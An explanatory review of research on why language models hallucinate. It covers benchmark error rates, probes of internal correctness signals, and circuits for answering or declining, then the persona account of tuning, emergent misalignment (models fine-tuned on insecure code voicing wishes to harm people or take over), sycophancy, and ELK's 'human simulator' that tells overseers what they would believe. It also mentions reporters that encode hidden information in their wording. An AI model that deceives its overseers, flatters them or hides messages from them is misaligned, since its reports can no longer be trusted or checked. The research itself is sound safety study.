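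Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on Google's FACTS benchmark when answering from memory and 73.2% when answering with search. Search seems to have an even bigger effect here, but the two sets contain different questions, so the difference could come partly from their difficulty. The 30.6% also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, and Claude Opus 4.5 had declined to answer about a third of SimpleQA's questions.

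Reasoning helps less, and not in every model. On average in HalluHard, it lowered GPT-5's rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's reasoning mode did slightly worse than its ordinary one. More reasoning is not always better either. On the legal questions, the amount of reasoning had these effects:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | – |
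| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

With more effort, both models also cited more sources and made more claims the judge could check, so they had more chances to be wrong.

Reasoning also had a small effect in *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial worlds whose true state is known. On its hardest set of grid-world tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 19.5% of the time without reasoning and 17.8% with it. The lowest rate on those tasks was 15.5%, from o3, a much older model that had hallucinated more than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. A model's rank on one kind of hallucination is evidently a poor predictor of its rank on another.

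Larger models generally do better. The HalluHard average falls from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and among the Claude 4.5 models it falls from 79.5% for Haiku to 60.0% for Opus. But developers may also train the larger models differently, so these comparisons don't measure size alone. The Open Data Institute found that smaller models often matched larger ones on questions about public services, where much of the information is on official websites.

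Tuning probably has most influence over whether a model answers when it is unsure. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon had similar accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and Carbon about 5%. They took different versions of the test, but most models scored lower on Carbon's version, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain Carbon's lower error rate. A difference in knowledge would probably show up mainly in accuracy. The experiments with Qwen 3 4B also showed that different tuning can make the same base model decline half of the subjects or almost none.

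Models may be less cautious in long answers than in short ones. Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and papers and others about ones that did not exist. The models declined far more often than they had in long answers. They were better at declining questions about invented items than about obscure ones, perhaps because obscure items are familiar enough to prompt a guess. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, particularly on obscure items, so whether a model declines doesn't depend only on tuning.

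Search and reasoning also depend on post-training, which teaches a model when to search, what to take from the pages it finds, and how to reason at length before answering. Turning search off shows what the finished assistant loses without it, but does not separate the benefit of the documents from the benefit of training the model to use them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind these assistants, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison between base and tuned versions for them. Carbon's low error rate could come from training it to decline questions, from better signals of uncertainty in the base model, or from an extra check before it answers.

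## Whether a tuned model reports what it knows or imitates an expert

An error rate shows how often a model is wrong but not why. A model that names the wrong university for a scientist may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it and still given another. Better tuning could bring out the right answer only if the model had learned it.

### Missing facts and unused ones

Suppose the scientist studied at York and the model answers Leeds. There are three possibilities, and each should leave different traces:

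| What the model has stored | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| York | York turns up when the model reasons first or answers many times, and its internal activity favours York over Leeds |
| Not York, but a sign that Leeds is a guess | York is no more common than other guesses, but the internal activity marks Leeds as doubtful |
| Neither | Nothing inside the model separates Leeds from a right answer |

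A model can have an internal signal that its wrong answer, Leeds, is a guess without having stored the correct answer, York. That signal would be enough for the model to decline to answer, but tuning could not turn it into the correct answer. So evidence that a model can detect its own error doesn't show that it has stored the correct fact.

At least some of the strongest models seem to store many facts that they fail to recall, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found for GPT-5.2. This doesn't explain why a model that fails to recall a fact confidently gives another answer instead.

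### The assistant as a character

One answer is that a tuned model writes what a particular character would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, sets out this view and credits earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. On this view, a base model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write, so it learns to simulate them. Tuning then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

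The view explains some odd hallucinations that developers had no reason to train for, in which models make claims that a human assistant could have made truthfully. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer.

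The character also seems to depend on the chat format. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with the technical data of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. Tuning still has some effect outside the Assistant's replies. When a user's message promised a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

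Marks and colleagues use a story to explain what a character's mistake can mean. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe it, or may have another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the coded message would count against Marks and colleagues' view. Since a character can be wrong whether or not the author knows the truth, the story doesn't settle whether a model that answers Leeds has stored York.

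In one example, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its reasoning confirmed the sum, so the model clearly had the right answer, but it began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because the model treats them as trick questions.

The view also suggests why tuning might encourage guessing. Marks and colleagues predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who supplies an obscure birthday is presumably an expert on birthdays, so the example makes the model more likely to portray such an expert, even if it has never learned the date. This explanation is close to nostalgebraist's "ideal expert" account.

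The main problem with the view that a tuned model portrays a character is that few mistakes could refute it. Marks and colleagues attribute human-like mistakes to the character, and they explain strange ones, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, by the limited ability of the model portraying it. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater took a blunter view in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), arguing that language models have no concern for truth at all. They used "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. This differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it.

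The best argument that a tuned model imitates an expert is that neither text prediction nor RLHF directly rewards truth, so the model produces a true birthday and an invented one by the same process. Training on automatic fact-checks is a partial exception.

"Concern" is hard to test in a computer program, but researchers can test a narrower version of the claim by checking whether any information a model has about the truth of its answer affects what it says. "Indifferent" is a fair description if that information has no effect, but too strong if researchers can change the output by changing the information.

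### Signs of error inside the model

As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads these numbers and predicts whether the model's answer is right. A typical probe calculates

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. The language model itself doesn't change.

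Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are AUC scores for the tuned models, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Llama, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
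|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| The model's lowest raw score for an answer token | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe before the answer begins | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Before the model writes a word, its activations already predict fairly well whether its answer will be right, which is early enough to be used in deciding whether to decline. But on Llama's trivia answers, the best probe of these activations reached 0.83, only slightly better than the 0.79 from a signal available to anyone who can see the model's output scores.

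To test whether the models had the right answers, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For the tuned Mistral model, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question. The gains were largest on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong one, or gave many different answers. The probe made almost no difference on questions that the model mostly answered correctly.

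These results suggest that a model can favour the right answer internally while usually producing a wrong one. They don't prove it, because the probe was trained on thousands of marked answers, and some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. The probe could also pick the right answer only if it was among the 30 candidates. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study errors rather than fix them.

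Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict what sort of mistake a model would make over 30 attempts at a question. The probes' AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Popular misconceptions are likely to produce such repeated errors.

### What a probe measures

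Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, tested them on the others, and concluded that models have several separate signals for truth. If there were one general signal, a probe trained on trivia should also find mistakes in arithmetic. Most probes scored above chance on the other datasets, but they rarely beat a method that uses only the model's output scores. The scoring was also generous, because it gave full credit to a probe that consistently labeled right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. Probes did carry over between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

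Some of these signals may have little to do with the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, tuned and reasoning models. They blocked the flow of information from the key words of each question to the rest of the text, then checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers but barely changed for others, even when they gave the model the answer without the question.

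A probe that judges "It is Columbia" without the question must be using something about the answer itself, since it can't check whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Luo and colleagues found that signals from the answer alone were most common on obscure subjects, where the models were also less accurate, while signals that depended on the question were more common for well-known facts. When a model lacks the fact, a successful probe may therefore be detecting what an invented answer looks like.

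The way Luo and colleagues sorted the answers could explain part of this pattern. If blocking the question made the probe label nearly every answer false, the label would change mainly on answers it had first labeled true, and those would be correct more often anyway. But they also found both kinds of signal in a separate test that used only correct answers, so the distinction is probably real, though its link to stored knowledge is less certain.

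Probing also requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use it on closed assistants. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

### Why a model answers anyway

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had found internal features for known and unknown names. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, cite research in which mechanisms for recognising names caused hallucinations when they misfired. This could happen if, for example, a model had seen a scientist's name often enough to recognise it but had not learned where she studied.

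Nguyen and colleagues looked more generally at how ten tuned models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, decide between answering and declining. Their questions included some with no known answer and others whose supporting text was missing. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its raw scores for two sets of possible first tokens:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

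A contains tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know", C contains all other tokens, and z is a token's raw score. A positive Δ means the top answering token scores higher than the top declining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top declining one. The sign of Δ matched whether the model's full reply answered or declined 97.6% of the time.

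All ten models tended to have a lower Δ on unanswerable questions, so they contained information about which questions were unanswerable. But Δ was still zero or higher on 11% to 41% of those questions, depending on the model.

Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the parts of each network responsible. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They pushed all the gates towards closed, then towards open, and noted which ones resisted. Typically, about 5% of the parts mattered. Parts that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while parts that favoured declining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer.

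Changing the strength of these parts changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence against strict indifference. Strengthening the parts that favour declining reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 30% to 20%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they wrongly declined from 32% to 42%. The models became more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

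A small network trained to read these parts chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves, and cut wrongful declining from 32% to 13%. A network of the same size that read randomly chosen other parts scored only 69%. So the models contained useful information that they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. That information isn't found only in the circuit, since an earlier detector that reads a model's activations more broadly reached 79%.

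The experiment covered only unanswerable questions. A model that invents an answer to an answerable question, such as where a scientist studied, fails in a different way, because it lacks the fact or does not recall it. Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but they explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Inaccuracy as a character trait

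If tuning shapes a character, training a model on one kind of wrong answer might change its answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues describe several experiments in which this happened. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, which is known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report that training on incorrect medical answers can have a similar effect.

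Their explanation is that training makes some ideas about what the Assistant is like more likely and others less likely. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably not a competent, well-meaning assistant, and may be malicious. As evidence, they cite experiments in which the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned, since writing insecure code on request is little evidence of a person's motives.

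In a related experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, which was correct for most of the 1880s. The old names probably made the Assistant seem like a nineteenth-century character, and the model answered as that character would. The model presumably still had the correct number, 50, so tuning can evidently change a factual answer without changing whether the model has the fact.

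Evidence also comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. Raising or lowering its activity strengthened or weakened the misaligned behaviour, and the feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes similar patterns of activity that control character traits, and includes making up facts among changes in a model's personality. According to Marks and colleagues, one such pattern corresponds to a tendency to hallucinate, and training data or prompts can strengthen or weaken it. They caution that researchers may find features carried over from pretraining easier to understand than new ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

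These findings suggest that correctness is partly a learned attitude. Careless examples might make a model less careful on subjects they don't cover, and a developer who corrected only the false claims in one subject could miss the wider effect. But the experiments mostly used deliberately harmful or peculiar answers, so they don't show how much damage a few honest mistakes do. They also don't show that training a model on careful answers about medicine would make it accurate about history.

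### Saying what a person would believe

Training on human judgements creates a further problem when people can't tell what is true. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a building's machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the prediction that looks best. Some actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them could put a fake diamond in front of the camera.

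The predictor must somehow represent the fake in order to predict the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases that people can judge. The reporter might learn to translate the predictor's information into plain language (the "direct translator") or to work out what a person watching the video would conclude (the "human simulator").

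| Case | Camera shows | Diamond really there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, used in training | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft, used in training | Empty pedestal | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with a convincing fake, after training | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss, and the data doesn't favour the honest one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss. Suppose the labellers get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The human simulator matches every label and has an average loss of about 0.01, while the direct translator disagrees with the 20 wrong labels and has an average loss of about 0.10.

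An assistant trained on ratings is in a similar position when its raters can't check an answer. Sycophancy and the persuasive wrong answers that RLHF produced in earlier experiments show that training can reward answers people accept over answers that are true. Researchers could measure those failures because they had the right answers, without which they couldn't have told the two reporters apart.

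Asking a model whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks whether it is now completely honest, it says yes.

Probes have the same weakness. Their training labels come from questions people can answer, where the truth and what well-informed people believe are almost always the same. A probe could learn either one and score equally well. Known misconceptions help to separate what is true from what most people believe, but we can't test a probe on mistakes that nobody has discovered.

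### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

In Christiano and colleagues' approach, one person proposes a training method and another looks for any plausible case in which it would fail. A single such case is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to have a person secretly tamper with the building and then label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera software, and the person tampering exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will get the label wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 will get it right, but it would still miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.

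Another proposal is to have AI systems teach people more, so that the labels reflect better understanding. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict something may be much easier than explaining it, so human understanding could always lag behind. A third proposal is to find whatever picture of the world predicts best and have people adopt it. That picture might have no concept corresponding to "diamond", in which case people couldn't use it to answer the question.

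In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives a counterexample to each. For example, some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary between situations that look the same on camera, since a human simulator would give the same answer each time. But a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Others suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system, but the reporter could encode information for that system in its choice of words.

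Another idea was to penalise the reporter for sudden changes in its answer. For example, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The human simulator would abruptly switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", while the direct translator's answer would stay the same. But if the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, a tiny internal change, such as adding the word "not", could stand for a large change in the world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer suddenly too.

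These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They are concerned about systems that understand things people don't, and for those a method that usually works is less reassuring than it would be for simple factual questions, such as when someone was born.

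*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluation is, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. The hope is that the model will extend the pattern beyond any evaluator it trained with. It could extend the pattern towards the truth, or towards what an exceptionally thorough person would believe. Researchers can test this on a small scale by training with labels from non-experts and checking the answers against those of experts, but they can't run the same check on questions that experts get wrong.
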